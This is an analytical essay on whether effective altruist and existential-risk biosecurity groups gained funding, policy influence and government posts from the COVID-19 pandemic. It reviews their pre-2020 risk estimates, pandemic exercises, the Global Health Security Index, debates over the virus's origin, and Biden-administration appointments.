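# Whether effective altruist and existential-risk biosecurity groups gained standing from COVID-19

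## Who warned of a pandemic before 2020, and what they warned of

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among academics in Oxford and donors in the United States, and at first focused mostly on malaria and global poverty. Some of its members turned to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. They reasoned that extinction would prevent all future generations from existing as well as kill the present one, so even a small reduction in that risk could justify a lot of spending. Disease was an obvious candidate, and by 2017 EA money was going into biosecurity, which covers measures against harm from natural, accidental or deliberate biological threats.

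Groups with EA funding had spent the years before COVID-19 urging governments to prepare for a severe pandemic. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on why states should guard against biological catastrophe, cites the World Health Organization's estimate of around fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. One might expect the pandemic to have raised these groups' standing. Standing here means influence, as measured by posts in government, funding, access to decision-makers, and policies that governments adopt. Gains on one measure need not bring gains on the others. A think tank can gain funding while ministers ignore it, and an expert can take a government post that comes with no budget.

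### Three groups, often treated as one

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the main EA-aligned funder of biosecurity. Much of the thinking came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The circle was small, and people moved between its organizations. Andrew Snyder-Beattie was at the Oxford institute when he co-wrote a 2017 paper on extinction from bioweapons, and two years later he was handling a $20 million biosecurity grant for Open Philanthropy. The Cambridge institute's researchers also worked with people outside this circle, joining ecologists, epidemiologists and government scientists on *80 questions for UK biological security* (2021), by Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues.

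The organizations that Open Philanthropy funded were mostly older than EA and had other origins. The largest recipient was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS), a think tank founded in 1998 that studies epidemics and biological threats. Its founding director, D. A. Henderson, had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works on all weapons of mass destruction, has a biosecurity program. With CHS, it produces an index of how well 195 countries are prepared, which is part of the work NTI describes in *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. Georgetown University's health security center was also in this group. Staff at these organizations spoke to EA audiences but did not think of themselves as existential-risk researchers. In her talk *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* at an EA conference, Crystal Watson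 of CHS (2018) said that the center came from traditional biosecurity.

The big global health funders were not part of effective altruism. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a London medical charity, had far more money than Open Philanthropy and worried about infectious disease in general, including the diseases that kill people in poor countries every year. Both backed CEPI, a vaccine funder they launched with several governments in 2017. Any benefit CEPI got from COVID-19 is therefore not evidence that effective altruists benefited. Outsiders could easily group them all together, because CHS, Open Philanthropy and the Gates Foundation were all involved in the best-known pandemic exercise of 2019.

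### What each of them feared

Much of the EA money went toward a narrow class of event, the global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR). In 2017, CHS researchers proposed defining a GCBR as a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster that governments and the private sector together could not control. Watson used the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as her shorthand for the lower bound. Gregory Lewis of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed a much higher threshold in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, which he wrote for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group with roots in EA. He suggested that a biological event would begin to threaten civilization if it killed about 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, but conceded that this threshold was guesswork and highly controversial.

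They also disagreed about the likely source. Claire Zabel (2017), then at Open Philanthropy, told effective altruists that the funder ranked deliberate attack as the biggest risk, laboratory accidents in the middle and natural outbreaks low. Her case for ranking natural outbreaks low rested mostly on base rates. No disease has ever wiped out humanity or, in recent times, come close to bringing down civilization, and she knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen driving a mammal species to extinction. She added that modern medicine helps, and that very lethal germs tend to leave their hosts bedridden before they can infect many others. But she thought air travel, trade and the fragility of an interdependent economy added to the risk. She also noted that engineering removes some of the natural limits on pathogens, and that the cost of making DNA was falling fast. Zabel presented her views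 as preliminary and said many in the field would disagree.

In 2017, staff at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries, including biologists, historians of plague, public health officials and existential-risk researchers. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) reported that these experts had no readily shared definition of a "global catastrophic biological risk". Most thought first of the Black Death, the 1918 influenza or the next influenza pandemic, while those who followed biotechnology worried more about engineered germs. Some found the term awkward, and others thought it might alienate poorer countries, whose everyday diseases it leaves out. The team therefore advised campaigners to say "pandemic" instead, as a memorable stand-in. This was sensible advice for getting a hearing,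 but an official who listened to such a campaigner in 2019 might not have known whether the subject was a bad influenza year or an engineered germ that could end civilization.

An informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median estimate was 60% for a natural pandemic that kills at least a million people and 30% for an engineered one. For a pandemic that kills at least a billion, participants rated an engineered one more likely, at 10% compared with 5% for a natural one. Their median estimate for extinction was 40 times as high for an engineered pandemic as for a natural one.

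Surveys of that sort measure opinion, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, also tried to estimate the risk from historical data. Their bioterrorism model uses the finding that deaths in terrorist attacks follow a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the toll makes an attack about three times rarer. Extending that pattern to five billion deaths gives a probability of about 14 in a million for any one attack. They assumed one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that so large a toll would lead to human extinction, which gave a risk of 1.4 in a million per year. They made a similar calculation for war. For pathogen research, they took an existing estimate of the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident starts a pandemic and multiplied it by eight to cover deliberate misuse and the rest of the world. They then assumed that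 one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, a figure they called somewhat arbitrary.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-known estimates in *The Precipice*, which he wrote before the pandemic and published in March 2020. He put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones.

| Estimate | Natural pandemics | Engineered pandemics or bioweapons |
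|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 (extinction by 2100) | 0.05% | 2% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, pathogen research (per century) | none given | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, bioterrorism (per century) | none given | 0.014% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, biowarfare (per century) | none given | 0.005% |
| Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe by 2100) | 0.01% | 3.3% |

Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than two hundred times the highest of the three models. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad concluded that the relevant chapter contains hardly any argument for this figure. Ord lists laboratory escapes, but nobody thinks that the escape of something like the 1918 virus carries a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilization. He describes the size of the Soviet bioweapons program but not how far it fell short of producing a weapon that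 could change a war. He spends only one sentence on the idea that states might build a doomsday germ as a deterrent. A government-commissioned study of risky virus research, about a thousand pages long, modeled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. Thorstad also pointed out that the fossil record and the recovery of societies after past plagues both suggest that the risk from natural pandemics is very low, and that Ord gives no positive reason for choosing 1 in 10,000.

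Thorstad added that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to produce one existential catastrophe. A reader fairly replied that one should imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier. The same reader made a stronger point about engineered germs, which is that the danger comes from future biology, in 2085 for example, and no one can have data on that yet. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had noted a similar limit in their own models, which draw on the past and so miss the spread of better tools. Most of the gap between their numbers and Ord's therefore comes from a judgment about future technology, and Thorstad is right that Ord asserts that judgment more than he argues for it. Before 2020, then, the warning most particular to EA was also the one with the least evidence behind it, while epidemiologists generally agreed that another serious natural pandemic was likely.

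### Who paid

In January 2017 Open Philanthropy gave CHS $16 million over three years, its largest biosecurity grant until then. It argued in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) that hardly anyone in biosecurity was working on global catastrophes and that the field had little independent policy research or advocacy. CHS relied largely on government grants and contracts, which Open Philanthropy thought made the center less candid and tied up its senior staff in fundraising. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to raise the center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. Roughly $1.5 million a year would free staff from projects they thought less important, and another $1 million or more would pay for new hires, including a communications director.

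Even with the grant, CHS was to spend only about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy noted that it gave these risks higher priority than CHS did, but it was not much concerned, because disease surveillance and a system for distributing medicines are useful in both small and huge outbreaks. Although the two organizations worried about different risks, they could therefore agree on much of what a government should buy.

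NTI received $6 million over three years in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy, and then another $1.9 million. NTI announced the second grant in *NTI Receives Grant to Further Efforts to Counter Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, along with its hiring of Jaime Yassif, who had been the program officer behind Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants to NTI and CHS. In September 2019 CHS received a second large award, which Open Philanthropy's later notice, also titled *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, puts at $20,192,755 over three years. Open Philanthropy updated that sum in July 2022, so some of it may date from after the pandemic began.

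These four grants total about $44 million. That was a lot for a field that, according to Zabel, people had left for lack of funding and young people struggled to enter. But it was very little compared with government spending. Lewis estimated that the United States alone planned to spend around $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

Other EA donors gave very little to pandemic work. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists who care about the distant future, had made five grants for pandemics by December 2020, worth $114,000 in all. It had given about 19 times as much to work on AI. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, lists the donations they report. CHS ranked 58th among the recipients, with $257,000 from 17 donors, including gifts made after 2020. The only other biosecurity specialist in the top hundred was a firm called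 Telis Bioscience, with $250,000 from a single donor. Together the two received less than half of one percent of the money that went to the top hundred.

These rough counts leave out time and careers. 80,000 Hours listed global catastrophic biological risks among the most pressing problems, yet Zabel told her audience in 2017 that not many effective altruists worked in biosecurity. Among effective altruists, only one foundation both saw the pandemic coming and backed that concern with money.

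### The exercises

Most officials who met this network before 2020 probably did so through a tabletop exercise, in which prominent people play government or industry leaders and react to a scripted disaster. CHS had used the format long before Open Philanthropy existed. In its 2005 exercise, Atlantic Storm, former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack.

Open Philanthropy funded Clade X, a pandemic exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held in Washington on May 15, 2018. Ten players acted as the president's security advisers. The center's *Clade X* lists them, including Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, Julie Gerberding, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Susan Brooks, then a member of the House of Representatives. In the script, a fringe group that wants fewer humans on Earth releases an engineered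 virus, a human parainfluenza strain with genetic elements of the much deadlier Nipah virus. There is no vaccine, and 150 million people die, 15 million of them Americans. This was the kind of threat that effective altruists feared, but the resulting recommendations were mostly conventional. *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) set six goals for the United States, including new vaccines within months instead of years, a stronger public health system and a plan for using the country's hospitals in a catastrophe. Only one goal, an international strategy on research that increases pandemic risks, dealt with where an engineered virus might come from. NTI later helped put on a version for congressional staff, again with Open Philanthropy's support (*NTI | bio Brings Clade X to the Hill*).

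Event 201, held on October 18, 2019, became famous because of its timing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS) ran it in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, and Open Philanthropy helped fund it. The scenario was a new coronavirus that passes from animals to people and kills 65 million. CHS's *Event 201* lists 15 players, many of them from businesses such as a hotel chain, an airline and a delivery company. Others were George Gao, the head of China's CDC; Jane Halton, the chair of CEPI; and Avril Haines, a former deputy national security advisor. On January 17, 2020, CHS (2020) and its partners published seven joint recommendations, which called for larger stockpiles, more capacity to make vaccines and tests quickly, plans to keep trade and travel going, and better ways to fight misinformation. Engineered pathogens, EA's particular worry, did not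 come up, so the exercise that most resembled COVID-19 was also the one that addressed that worry least.

### Three tests of cause

If a CHS researcher took a government job in 2021, the pandemic might explain it, but so might a new president with posts to fill, or twenty years of work on epidemics. Three tests help separate these explanations, though none is conclusive on its own.

One test is whether a group's standing changed after 2020, and it was not low before then. Former senators and cabinet-level officials were already giving their time to CHS exercises. Watson said in 2018 that she had an indication that Clade X was influencing a bill in the House. Haines sat on an NTI advisory group on biology before COVID-19. In its history of CHS, Open Philanthropy judged that the center's influence on policy had been strong around the anthrax attacks of 2001 and less evident in later years,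 partly because the government had lost interest. The attacks seem to have raised the center's influence for a while, without help from EA.

Another test is whether similar experts without EA ties gained as much standing. There were many, including the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who had co-written *Deadliest Enemy*, a book on pandemics, and laid out its nine-point crisis agenda in *Global Health Security* (2017). If people like Osterholm rose as far as CHS staff did, then governments wanted knowledge of epidemics, and the EA connection added little. The comparison is clearest for the Oxford and Cambridge researchers and harder to make for CHS, whose staff were both EA grantees and mainstream public health experts. In *Protecting the Nation from Health Security Threats* (2017), Inglesby and Cicero began their case for preparedness with anthrax, SARS, bird flu, Zika and Ebola, as almost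 anyone in their profession would have.

The last test is whether decision-makers cited the earlier warnings when they acted. It is the weakest of the three, since officials borrow ideas without credit and also cite reports that had no effect on them. Praise from journalists does not count. Axios, in *We should have seen the coronavirus coming* (2020), named Event 201 among several warnings that should have been enough, and noted that the Trump White House had meanwhile broken up the global health security unit of the National Security Council and cut the CDC's work abroad. Some of the early attention was of no use to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. By late January 2020 people were asking whether its Event 201 exercise had predicted the outbreak in China, and the center had to explain, in *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), that it had made no prediction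 and did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people.

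## How far COVID-19 proved them right

COVID-19 tested some of the claims these groups had made outside their exercises. They had said that a severe pandemic was likely and that governments were not ready for one. Those closest to EA added that the gravest danger came from engineered germs. An unstated claim, and the reason to fund experts at all, was that people who had studied pandemics for years would give good advice when one came. The quality of that advice should have mattered most to an official choosing advisers in 2021.

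### A likely pandemic and unready governments

COVID-19 clearly supports the claim that a pandemic was likely, but one event is not enough to show how likely. It is consistent with the Oxford survey's 60% estimate for a natural pandemic with a million deaths, but it would also be consistent with 40% or 90%, and it is strong evidence only against a very low estimate such as 2%. Epidemiologists such as Osterholm had also been saying for years that a pandemic was likely, so COVID-19 does not set effective altruists apart.

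COVID-19 was also much smaller than the disasters that most worried EA donors. Its toll in the first two years was well below Watson's lower bound for a global catastrophic biological risk, and about a fiftieth of Lewis's threshold for a threat to civilization. Ord said in March 2020, in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, that COVID-19 was not a plausible existential threat and did not compare with the plague or the 1918 influenza. He held to that view in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from about four years after his book came out.

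The warning about preparedness was right and, if anything, too mild. Ord, a leading existential-risk researcher, had overestimated both the institutions and the public. He said in the same talk that he had entered the pandemic with very high regard for the World Health Organization (WHO) and the CDC, and that neither lived up to it. One explanation he had heard was that both had the necessary skills a generation ago but lost them through lack of practice. He had also written in *The Precipice* that a clear and present danger, such as an asteroid on course for Earth, would unite people. The pandemic united people for a few months, and then they divided along the usual national and party lines.

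Vaccines were the great exception. Ord recalled that experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, and several were ready within a year. CHS can claim a little credit for foresight, because its 2018 list of about fifteen technologies that could help against global catastrophic biological risks included self-amplifying mRNA vaccines. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus, so the immune system learns to recognize it. The self-amplifying kind also carries instructions for copying itself, which allows a smaller dose. The mRNA vaccines that worked so well in 2020 were the ordinary kind, and the American government had paid for much of the early research. CHS had picked a promising family of technologies, but others were already developing it.

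### The ranking that put America first

The network's most visible statement about preparedness was the Global Health Security Index, which NTI and CHS published in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit and with money from Open Philanthropy. They scored each country out of 100 in six categories: outbreak prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider risk environment. The average score was about 40, and they concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

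Both countries then did worse against COVID-19 than many with lower scores. The index's method helps explain the mismatch. It scored published evidence of capacity, such as laws, laboratories, plans and exercises, which rich countries with open governments have in plenty. Britain earned points for a pandemic plan that was written for influenza, and for exercises whose findings its government had not used to update its plans. The index also rewarded countries for avoiding travel restrictions, because international health rules discouraged them. Vietnam and New Zealand closed their borders early in the pandemic and kept their outbreaks small. None of the indicators could measure whether a country's leaders would act quickly.

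Researchers who compared the scores with deaths in the first year or so of the pandemic mostly found no link, or found that higher-scoring countries had fared worse. Official death counts are a poor measure because some countries miss many more deaths than others, but an analyst who reran one of the comparisons with excess deaths got a similar result. The WHO's evaluations of countries, on which the index draws, were no better at predicting deaths.

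The index's makers replied in April 2020 that a top score had never meant that the United States was ready, and that capacity is of little use if leaders fail to use it. In 2023 a team that included several of them found that countries with higher scores had somewhat lower excess mortality, after adjusting for age and uncounted deaths. They adjusted for age because rich countries have older populations and COVID-19 killed mainly the old. However, the result did not hold with estimates of excess deaths from the WHO or *The Economist*.

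Even on the kinder reading, the index's general message was much better than its ranking, and politicians noticed the ranking. On February 26, 2020, President Trump held up a chart of it at a press conference to show how well prepared the country was. He was citing this network's work during the crisis as a reason not to worry.

### Engineered germs, and a bet about them

COVID-19 is weak evidence about the risk from engineered pathogens. The people who feared these most had never denied that natural pandemics happen, and participants in the Oxford survey had rated engineered pandemics more likely than natural ones only at much larger death tolls. If COVID-19 arose naturally, it was the kind of pandemic that both they and people who thought their fears absurd would have expected to see first.

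The disagreement persisted through the pandemic. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included experts on biological risk and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that various causes would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the two groups nearly agreed about natural pathogens, with medians of 0.85% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. For other biological risks, the superforecasters generally gave lower figures than the experts.

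How far COVID-19 proved these groups right depends somewhat on whether the virus came from a laboratory, and two scientists had bet on roughly that question. Martin Rees, an astronomer and a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within six months starting no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2017 Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his optimism about human progress, bet $400 against him on Long Bets, a website for public wagers whose winnings go to charity.

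Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people could cause a biological disaster. He worried about terrorist groups and about lone misfits of the sort who write computer viruses. Pinker replied that nothing of the kind had ever happened, that very few people want senseless destruction, and that things tend to go wrong for those who do. The precedents he listed were tiny by comparison. A leak from a Soviet anthrax program had killed 66 people, the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five, and a cult that poisoned 751 people in Oregon had killed none.

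The size of the event was soon beyond dispute, which left only its cause to be settled. Matt Ridley, a science writer who is friends with both men and believes the virus came from a laboratory, wrote in *The Spectator* in December 2024 that governments had confirmed at least half a million deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by that December.

In *Betting men*, a letter to the same magazine, Pinker (2024) explained how he and Rees tried to settle their bet. Neither man had foreseen an event with such an unclear cause, so they had not written criteria for one. They quickly agreed that Rees would win if the virus came from a laboratory, and that the early consensus for an animal origin was not convincing enough to end the bet. When the forecasting site Metaculus set up a question about the virus's origin with a fixed test and deadline, they adopted it for their bet. Under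 the terms they agreed in 2022, Rees would win if two of eleven public health agencies had stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

This rule heavily favored Pinker, because health agencies rarely publish probabilities about politically contentious questions. The list consisted of the WHO, the CDC, Public Health England and their counterparts in China, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong and the European Union. When Ridley checked in December 2024, none had endorsed the laboratory-leak theory, and Public Health England no longer existed. Both he and Pinker expected Pinker to win the bet.

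By then both bettors thought a laboratory leak more likely than not, and Pinker told Ridley that he would put the probability at 0.6. Pinker conceded in his letter that winning would not resolve the scientific question. Rees did not seem to want vindication. When Ridley congratulated him on winning, Rees answered that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan, because identifying a culprit would further worsen relations between America and China.

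### Where the virus came from

The case for an animal origin centers on a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes the main studies. Two papers from 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around the market. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory suspected of leaking the virus, is elsewhere in the city. A 2024 paper found traces of the virus and of animals that can catch it in the same part of the market. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on all three papers, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pattern would arise by coincidence after a laboratory leak. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the scientists relied on incomplete data from the Chinese government.

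The case for a laboratory origin is circumstantial. In 2018, scientists at the Wuhan institute joined a proposal to insert furin cleavage sites, which can help a virus enter human cells, into bat coronaviruses related to SARS. The next year, a virus from that family appeared in Wuhan with a furin cleavage site. As Ridley stresses, no other known member of the family has one. But an American defense research agency had declined to fund the proposal, and no one has shown that the work went ahead.

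Several bodies have weighed all this, with different results:

| Who judged | When | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | March 2024 | 74% likely to be natural |
| CIA | January 2025 | Laboratory more likely, low confidence |
| WHO advisory group | June 2025 | Evidence favors an animal origin, but inconclusive |

The superforecasters' figure comes from Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), which surveyed more than 50 of them after a long online discussion. A repeat poll in 2026 gave about the same result, according to *Open Thread 446* by the blogger Scott Alexander, who won $250,000 by betting that new evidence would not shift the superforecasters toward a laboratory leak. He admitted that his bet relied at least as much on how rarely people change their minds as on the merits of the case.

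*CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reports that the agency reached this low-confidence judgment by reviewing intelligence it already had, and that its analysts still considered both origins plausible. The Energy Department had earlier reached the same conclusion, also with low confidence, and the FBI's director had called a laboratory the most likely source. The CIA released its judgment a few weeks after the deadline for Rees's bet, and the agency was not on the list anyway.

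The WHO's group had 27 members from different countries and disciplines and worked for more than three years. WHO (2025) published the findings and noted that China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale, or information on safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. In *COVID's origins* (2026), 23 of the original members repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin, and that they cannot be certain without more data. The origin is still politically disputed. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory as the true origin, and senators were still questioning Anthony Fauci, the former head of the American infectious disease institute, about it in July 2026.

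In his talk, Ord said that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether the virus leaked from a lab. That reasonably describes the American intelligence agencies, but it overstates support for that view among scientists and forecasters. When the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, surveyed relevant experts, about one in five thought an accident more likely than a natural origin. A probability of about a quarter seems fair, which is still high for an accident that would have killed millions.

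If the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, Rees would deserve more credit than the terms of his bet allowed, and so would those who had long complained about risky virus research. But an accident would still differ from what effective altruists feared most. Zabel had ranked accidents below deliberate attack, and a mishap at a government institute is different from an attack by one of Rees's lone misfits. The leaked virus might also have been a natural one that scientists had collected. The news site Health Policy Watch reported that the WHO's group found the idea of deliberate manipulation largely unsupported. A leak that killed tens of millions would show that laboratory safety is poor, but not that an engineered germ could end civilization, which is the least supported step in Ord's estimate.

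### Advice in early 2020

The experts' advice was harder to defend than their warnings. On February 28, 2020, Amesh Adalja, a physician at CHS, gave a lecture on the new virus. He said that no country could contain it, even if some appeared to be doing so, and that governments should not try to do so with quarantines. When asked whether people should buy masks, he said that would be going overboard, though a sick person might wear a surgical one. New Zealand, Taiwan and Vietnam then kept the virus out, or nearly out, for a year or more. Adalja was right that it would spread in most other countries, but partly because many of them did not try very hard to stop it.

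Other experts at Johns Hopkins made similar mistakes. In early March they advised the public against homemade masks, and as late as March 6 they were not discouraging travel. They reversed their advice on masks by the end of the month. That was late given what people could have known, but still slightly before the CDC recommended cloth masks on April 3, and well before the WHO did in June. The comparison with other institutions is a fairer way to judge a donor's investment in CHS.

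Tom Inglesby, the center's director, did better than Adalja. In January 2020 he was already calling for an all-out effort to make more protective equipment, when many officials still saw the outbreak as China's problem. The center also got some credit for the Johns Hopkins map of cases that newspapers and governments everywhere relied on, though a different group at the university made it.

Researchers closer to the core of EA had a mixed record too. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded with the Future of Humanity Institute in February 2020, the participants saw that countries would need social distancing, but they mostly opposed travel bans. Opposing bans was the standard view among experts at the time, who thought that bans punished countries for reporting outbreaks and only delayed the spread. Later reviews of the evidence were more favorable to border controls, and delay greatly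 helped countries that used the time well.

Many effective altruists drew the more flattering lesson that if a few amateurs had done better than the CDC that spring, perhaps their way of thinking deserved more influence. They and the rationalists, an overlapping online community devoted to better reasoning, had worn masks and avoided crowds before health agencies told them to. Some built a calculator for estimating the risk of catching the virus on a particular outing.

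There are good reasons to doubt this inference. It usually comes from comparing the best remarks of one group with the worst remarks of another. A fair test would compare everything a sample of amateurs said in February and March 2020, including what they got wrong, with everything a sample of experts said. It would also need to include other professionals, such as vaccine companies and the scientists who developed tests, who were taking the virus seriously in January but are left out of most accounts.

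Bloggers and public health officials were also doing different jobs. A blogger can recommend masks to a few thousand careful readers and change his mind the next day, while an official speaks to millions of people, has to consider whether hospitals will run out of masks, and loses credibility with each reversal. Doing well as a blogger is only weak evidence that someone would do well as an official. The campaign that probably did most to spread homemade masks in the West, Masks4All, also came from outside the effective altruist and existential-risk communities. Its founder, the Czech writer Petr Ludwig, wanted other countries to adopt an idea that his own had taken up within about a week.

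### The Oxford forecasters

Epidemic Forecasting, a project that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute set up in early 2020, was the best test of what existential-risk researchers could contribute in a crisis. They combined mathematical models of the epidemic with the judgments of skilled forecasters, and published the results for governments and the public. In a paper published in *Science*, they also used first-wave data from 41 countries to estimate how much each government measure had slowed transmission. Closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing most face-to-face businesses each had a large effect. Stay-at-home orders added comparatively little once these measures were in place.

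This work was useful, but the researchers had wanted to do more. An early version of the paper included a survey of how much people minded each measure, comparing, for example, two weeks without bars with two months of compulsory masks. Governments could have used the results to weigh a policy's benefits against its burden on the public. Peer reviewers objected that the survey was subjective, and the team dropped the cost-benefit analysis to get the rest published. Reviewers also distrusted numbers based on forecasters' judgment.

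Project members later wrote a frank review of how they and their community had failed. They believed that by June 2020 they needed only $100,000 to $500,000 to be able to warn Western countries of new waves about three months ahead. A large funder outside EA offered money, but Oxford could not accept it in a way that let them hire forecasters in time. They then tried to route it through a charity, but the funder's vetting was too slow and costly for so small a grant. No EA funder provided the money instead. The members thought their project had done more good than any COVID-19 project that Open Philanthropy funded, though they acknowledged their conflict of interest. They never built the warning model, so nobody can check whether it would have worked.

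Many rationalists and effective altruists took precautions early but were slow to relax them, and some avoided fairly safe outdoor activities even after vaccination. Their distrust of official bodies was useful to them in early 2020, but it became a habit of dismissing everything that regulators published, including good summaries of the research.

The reviewers' main complaint about the United States was that the community had been right but had changed so little. According to the review, the community won the argument about masks among its own members but failed to influence Washington during the first wave. It had seemed well placed to do so, because it had ties to CHS through Open Philanthropy, and CHS staff knew people in the top health agencies. The forecasts that did influence Washington came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, to which the Gates Foundation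 had committed at least $400 million. The reviewers considered the institute's record on COVID-19 notoriously bad and thought it had probably misled governments, but among forecasters in the first wave only Imperial College London had more influence.

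## Who obtained posts in the United States government

Washington became easier to reach in November 2020, when Joe Biden won the presidential election and had about ten weeks to prepare a new COVID-19 policy. Over the next 14 months, people from three organizations that Open Philanthropy funded (CHS, NTI and Georgetown's health security center) advised Biden or took jobs in his administration. So did Jason Matheny, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. If anyone in this network turned a correct warning into a government post, it should be one of these five people:

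| Person | Government work before 2020 | Role with Biden | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Inglesby, CHS | Chaired a CDC advisory board, 2010–2019 | Health department adviser from February 2021, White House testing coordinator from January 2022 | COVID-19 |
| Rebecca Katz, Georgetown | State Department consultant, 2004–2019 | Campaign and transition adviser, 2020 | COVID-19 |
| Beth Cameron, NTI | Defense Department and National Security Council | Senior director at the National Security Council, January 2021 to spring 2022 | Health security and biodefense |
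| Caitlin Rivers, CHS | White House task force on predicting pandemics | Associate director of a new CDC center from August 2021 | Epidemic forecasting |
| Jason Matheny, Georgetown | Head of an intelligence research agency | White House, 2021–2022 | Technology and national security |

All five had worked for or advised the federal government before COVID-19, so the pandemic did not give any of them their start there. It could still have helped them return sooner or get better jobs.

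### Biden's COVID-19 advisers

On November 9, 2020, the Biden-Harris Transition (2020) named a COVID-19 advisory board of 13 doctors and public health experts. Its leaders were David Kessler, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); Vivek Murthy, a former surgeon general; and Marcella Nunez-Smith, a Yale professor who studies unequal access to health care. None of the 13 worked for CHS, NTI or the Georgetown center at the time. Cameron and Katz had lesser roles as advisers working with the board. According to *Hopkins alumni and faculty appointed to Biden's COVID-19 task force* (Mattoon, 2020), Inglesby joined the team that reviewed the Department of Health and Human Services for the incoming president.

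The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who had no EA ties, got a seat on the board itself. So did Rick Bright, who had run the government's program for developing vaccines and drugs against epidemics. All but three members had worked in government, according to BioCentury's *Biden sticks with science, public health expertise for COVID-19 advisory board* (2020). Biden's team seems to have picked people it knew or people who had served in earlier administrations.

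Katz fits that description well. She had advised Biden on COVID-19 for several months before the election, alongside Kessler and Murthy (Georgetown University Medical Center, *Georgetown's Rebecca Katz Named Advisor on Biden Coronavirus Task Force*, 2020). For 15 years before the pandemic, she had also consulted for the State Department on pandemic influenza, disease surveillance and the treaty that bans biological weapons. She started that work in 2004, long before any EA money went into biosecurity. COVID-19, not her EA funding, clearly explains why a presidential candidate wanted her advice in the middle of 2020.

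Inglesby went further. He began working with the health department in February 2021, and on January 12, 2022, the White House named him its testing coordinator, while Johns Hopkins kept his job open for him. Both posts dealt with COVID-19, not engineered germs or threats to civilization, and the second mostly involved getting test kits to households during the omicron wave. It is hard to give him much credit for the supply of tests, because the White House said on the day of his appointment that the country's capacity had already risen from 50 million tests a month in September to 300 million. The government was also about to release details of a plan to mail out 500 million home tests, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *White House selects Johns Hopkins epidemiologist as COVID-19 testing director*.

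Inglesby had influence in Washington well before this. WHO's short biography, *Dr Thomas V. Inglesby*, shows that he became chair of the CDC's outside advisers on preparedness in 2010. That was seven years before Open Philanthropy's first large grant to his center. The grant may still have made him better known in 2020, but there is no direct evidence for this, and experts without such help did at least as well. Rochelle Walensky, an HIV specialist from Harvard, became director of the CDC. In March 2022 Biden chose Ashish Jha, the dean of public health at Brown University, to coordinate the whole federal response to COVID-19, a more senior job than Inglesby's.

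### Cameron's return to the White House

The job closest to these groups' main concerns went to Beth Cameron, who ran NTI's biological program. In January 2021 she became senior director for global health security and biodefense at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Her task was to rebuild the office the Trump White House had broken up. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Joan Rohlfing*, NTI's leaders praised her foresight and cited the Global Health Security Index as an example.

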